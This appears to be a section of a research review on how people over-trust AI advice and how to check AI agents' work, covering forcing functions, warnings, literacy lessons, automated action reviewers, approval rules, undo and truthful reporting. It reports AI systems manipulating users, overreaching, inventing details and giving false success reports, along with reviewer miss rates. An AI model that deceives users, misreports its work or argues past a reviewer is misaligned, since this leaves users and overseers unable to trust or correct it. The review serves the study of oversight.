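Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether it matters if people see an AI's advice before or after making their own judgment. In the first, 150 people read witness statements and judged how likely three defendants were to be guilty. The AI's assessment fitted the statements for the first two defendants and contradicted them for the third. Wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw it before making their own judgment.

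Many public offices use that riskier order. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi rates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, and an official then confirms or changes the rating. Agudo and colleagues cite reports that officials disagreed with the system 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk reoffended.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer suits judgments that a person can make quickly. Someone who asks an assistant to search a year of payments for duplicates would lose the benefit of asking if they did the search first. People who have committed to an answer may also resist good advice. Fregosi and colleagues had everyone answer logic puzzles before seeing the AI's advice, and most people who answered wrongly then rejected correct advice if the AI sounded unsure.

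Forcing functions can also target an agent's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the five contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

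People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend that design. They accepted significantly fewer than people who answered the what-if questions, but not significantly fewer than people who had no forcing. The assumptions group also had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group without forcing in a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted the most flawed drafts. The designs did not measurably change people's workload or how often they rejected good drafts.

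In a test against manipulation, forcing people to reply to a warning also had no measurable benefit over letting them dismiss it. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that steered their decisions, for example towards a hotel with a lower rating and a higher price. Without a warning, people followed 72% of the steered recommendations. A timely warning that they could dismiss lowered this to 54%. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63%, which was not significantly different from either figure. The researchers suggest that writing a reply may have distracted people from examining the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention.

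The experiment scored only steered recommendations, so it can't show whether the warning would also discourage people from following good advice. The software that triggered the warnings matched the researchers' script on only about 80% of turns, so it would probably raise some false alarms in ordinary use.

A milder kind of forcing withholds part of an explanation so that people have to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more, perhaps because people can check an explanation of a route or a spelling correction almost at a glance.

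### Warnings, rewards and lessons

General warnings have had mixed results. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* describes a study by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that became less accurate over time. Calls for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to worsen it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, by Vicente and Matute, reports three experiments on medical decisions in which warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI. In the first, people learned what percentage of the AI's recommendations were wrong. Unlike a general call for scepticism, that figure gives people an idea of how much to doubt the AI.

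Incentives have a better record. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people followed wrong AI advice less when they earned money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, reward and feedback together raised accuracy whether the AI was right or wrong. Outside a laboratory, users rarely get rewards or feedback so promptly.

A short lesson about AI can make people more suspicious of its advice without making them better at judging it. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school either a brief introduction to ChatGPT or a longer text on how it works, where it fails and how to use it well. Students spent about four minutes on the longer text. Everyone then solved eight mathematics puzzles with advice from ChatGPT,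 half of which was wrong.

Students who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. But they also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity to the difference between right and wrong answers was about 0.4, compared with 0.7 for the others, and their threshold for rejecting an answer was lower. These figures are rough because there were so few students, but they suggest that the text made students more doubtful of answers in general without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

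Across both groups, students rejected wrong advice 69 times but then found the correct solution only 22 times. Students who took longer to decide tended to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones.

Other short lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, and another in which a brief caution that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. Practice may help too. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French students aged about 13 to 15, some of whom had attended a two-hour workshop two days earlier. In the workshop, students predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the reply and revised the prompt.

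The students then worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out necessary information. Students from the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% for the other students. The difference for good prompts (74% versus 79%) was not significant. When workshop students accepted a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their final scores were slightly higher (11.4 versus 10.3 out of 20).

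This effect is more selective than that of the four-minute text, but it concerns prompts more than answers, and the evidence is weaker. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than individual students at random, and they had to leave out 27 workshop students who missed the test. Nobody has measured how long the effect lasts.

### Teaching people a model's typical errors

Instead of teaching people that AI makes mistakes, a lesson could teach them where a particular model makes them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a weakness is worth teaching:

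coverage = (model's errors on this kind of question) ÷ (all the model's errors)

error ratio = (wrong answers to this kind of question) ÷ (right answers to this kind of question).

High coverage means one lesson could prevent many mistakes. A high error ratio means users lose few right answers by avoiding the model on such questions. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, so the model gets at least one in three such questions wrong. At exactly 0.5, a user who stops asking the model these questions loses two right answers for every wrong one avoided.

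On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five weaknesses that met this standard, which accounted for 38% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. Both models are now obsolete. If better models' remaining errors are scattered across many kinds of question, teaching people a few typical weaknesses will help them catch a smaller share of those errors.

In one study, 20 people said whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at predicting when the model would fail. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The session took up to 75 minutes.

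The lesson misled people about some subjects. The share of their predictions that were correct fell from 64% to 12% for questions on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning, though it rose from 13% to 87% for global facts. Stringham and colleagues think people applied descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't fit.

An earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, with the same questions and descriptions, found that teaching did not help people answer more questions correctly when they used the AI. Both results can be true, because someone who knows that the AI will probably get a question wrong may not know the answer either. The teaching is more useful to people who can ask someone else or leave the question unanswered.

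### Clarifying questions

Developers can also make the AI's wording match its accuracy. This helps people judge its answers, but some people reject a right answer when it is hedged. The assistant can also ask the user questions before it answers, so that its answer fits what the user wants.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, found that such questions also make people less careful. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip, each with three stated requirements. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. Each person saw one recommendation that met every requirement and two that each broke one. The table shows the averages.

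| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People were most likely to miss an error in something the assistant had asked about. For example, it might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, follow that preference, and recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it within a week. People accepted 60% of recommendations with this kind of error, compared with 43% when the error was in something the assistant had not asked about. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people felt the matter was settled, or that the recommendation seemed well considered because it reflected their choice.

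The experiment fixed the number of errors in advance, but in real use clarifying questions should prevent some. If people accept 52% of wrong recommendations after questions and 39% without them, the questions must prevent at least a quarter of all errors or people will accept more errors overall. If questions cut wrong recommendations from 20 in every 100 to 10, people will accept about 5 wrong ones instead of 8, along with more right ones. Clarifying questions can therefore improve an assistant even though they make its remaining errors harder to catch.

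### Judging what the agent did

After a cancellation, the household assistant's application could fetch the subscription's status from the provider and display it beside the word "Done", without passing it through the language model. The user would see an action record as well as the agent's account of it. In the example where 5% of success reports were false, a check that took a dollar's worth of time was worthwhile only if a false report would cost more than about $25. With the status on the screen, the check might take ten cents' worth of time, which would lower the threshold to about $2.50.

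A record helps only if people read and understand it. A log full of account identifiers would mean little to most users, and the *PaperTrail* experiment found that people don't always act on evidence they can see.

The best evidence for preferring the record of an agent's actions to the agent's account of them comes from automated review, in which a second AI system checks actions before they run. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue for a risky action, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. When Anthropic included the prose and the results of the tool calls, the reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach. It missed the fewest cases when it saw only the tool calls, but then it also blocked things that users had clearly asked for, so a reviewer needs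 to compare the action with the request.

Withholding the rest can keep the reviewer from spotting invented details. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

Automated review also involves a tradeoff between missing overreach and blocking harmless work. Anthropic's reviewer starts with a quick check that missed 6.6% of overreach and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower check of the flagged actions cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, but raised missed overreach to 17%. That 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. A mistaken block usually does little harm, because the agent can try a safer method. Anthropic recommends the reviewer for people who would otherwise let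 the agent run without checks, but not as a substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

### Which actions should need approval

Asking for approval less often could give users time to examine each request. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions an hour, two of them harmful. In five minutes, a user could glance at all 100 for three seconds each or study ten for 30 seconds each.

We assume that the user refuses 20% of harmful actions at a glance and 80% at full attention, and wrongly refuses 2% of harmless actions in both cases. These rates are not based on measurements. Actions that don't need approval go ahead.

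| Requests per hour | Harmful actions stopped (of 2) | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 100, at a glance | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 10 chosen at random, at full attention | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 10 that include 60% of the harmful actions, at full attention | 0.96 | 0.2 |

Reviewing ten requests carefully stops more harmful actions than glancing at a hundred only if those ten include more than a quarter of the harmful actions. If the agent chose the ten at random, the user would stop fewer than by glancing at all hundred.

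One way to choose which actions need approval is to include only the irreversible ones. Suppose one of the two harmful actions would destroy files worth $1,000, and the other would cause a $10 inconvenience that the user could reverse. If the ten requests include only the first, the user prevents an average loss of $800, compared with about $200 if they glance at every action.

Claude Code's automatic mode uses a similar rule to decide which actions its reviewer checks. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, go ahead without review. So do edits inside the user's project, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. Commands and most actions that reach outside the project go to the reviewer. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, the agent stops and a person has to decide. The rule fits programming better than household tasks,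 where just reading something, such as private messages, can do irreversible harm.

It is also uncertain whether people would study ten requests more carefully than a hundred. In Yan's simulated day, people did not stop more overreach when they received fewer requests or wrote their own permission rules. If people paying full attention caught only 30% of the harmful actions they reviewed, the ten requests would have to include more than two thirds of all harmful actions for careful review to catch more than glancing at all 100.

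### Undo, delay and recovery

Undo takes none of the user's time when the agent has acted correctly, which is most of the time, whereas an approval request interrupts them every time. But undo works only if the user notices the mistake before it is too late. With an undo period, the expected loss from an action is

(chance of error) × [(chance of noticing in time) × (cost of undoing) + (chance of not noticing) × (full loss)].

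Suppose there is a 3% chance that a cancellation will delete photographs worth $5,000 to the family, and that restoring the account within a month takes $5 worth of time. Without any safeguard, the expected loss is $150. An approval request that stops 60% of such errors lowers the expected loss to $60. An undo period lowers it to about $30 if someone has an 80% chance of noticing the error in time, or about $75 if the chance is 50%.

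The agent's reports can affect that chance. A user who reads "Done; nothing else is affected" has little reason to look for missing photographs. Jason Lemkin nearly didn't use a working rollback because Replit's agent had told him it would fail. A visible undo button that works without the agent would avoid this problem.

A delay before an action, such as holding an email for ten minutes, gives the user time to stop an action that can't be reversed later. But it also slows down every correct action, and doesn't help if nobody checks the email in that time. Undo and delay could also make people less careful, since people in the robot experiment by Salem and colleagues were more willing to follow odd requests when they could reverse the effects.

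Some damage can't be repaired with an undo button. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines harm recovery as steering an agent from a harmful state of the system back to a safe one in a way that matches people's preferences. If an agent has installed malicious software, for example, it could disconnect the computer and stop the program, restore a backup, or erase the disk and replace every password.

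Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of recovery plans. People generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted plans to thorough ones with longer-term benefits, but agreement between two people judging the same pair was low (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Members of a household might similarly disagree about whether to restore the cancelled account immediately or first find out what else the assistant changed.

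The researchers trained a model on these preferences to choose among an agent's possible recovery plans, and tested it on 50 computer tasks that began after the harm had occurred. People rated the recoveries it chose 120 Elo points higher than the unaided agent's, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. But the method works only after something has detected the harm, so it can't help while everyone believes an agent's false confirmation that the task is done.

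### Training and testing for truthful reports

Training an agent to report truthfully could reduce the number of errors that users accept, without taking any of their time. OpenAI's attempt had limited success, since most of its later models' reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

Developers publish many of their safety tests in system cards, which accompany new models. According to Anthropic, the card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the model's tendency to take initiative beyond what the user intended. Overreach is a different problem from false reporting, because an agent that stays within its instructions can still report work it has not done. To decide how far to believe "Done", a user would need to know how often the agent's reports disagree with the record of its actions.

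A single score for false reports would not be enough, because an agent could get a perfect score by never reporting success. Suppose two agents each complete 90 of 100 tasks. The first reports all 90 successes but also reports 47% of its ten failures as successes, so about five of its reports are false. The second reports only half of its successes and reports 13% of its failures as successes, so about one of its reports is false. The second agent makes three or four fewer false reports, but 45 of its finished tasks look unfinished. If checking each of those takes a dollar's worth of time, the second agent is better only if a false report costs more than about $13.

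The tasks in such a test also need to be long enough that an agent might stop early. The score should come from comparing each report with the record, not from an AI judge that reads the agent's messages.
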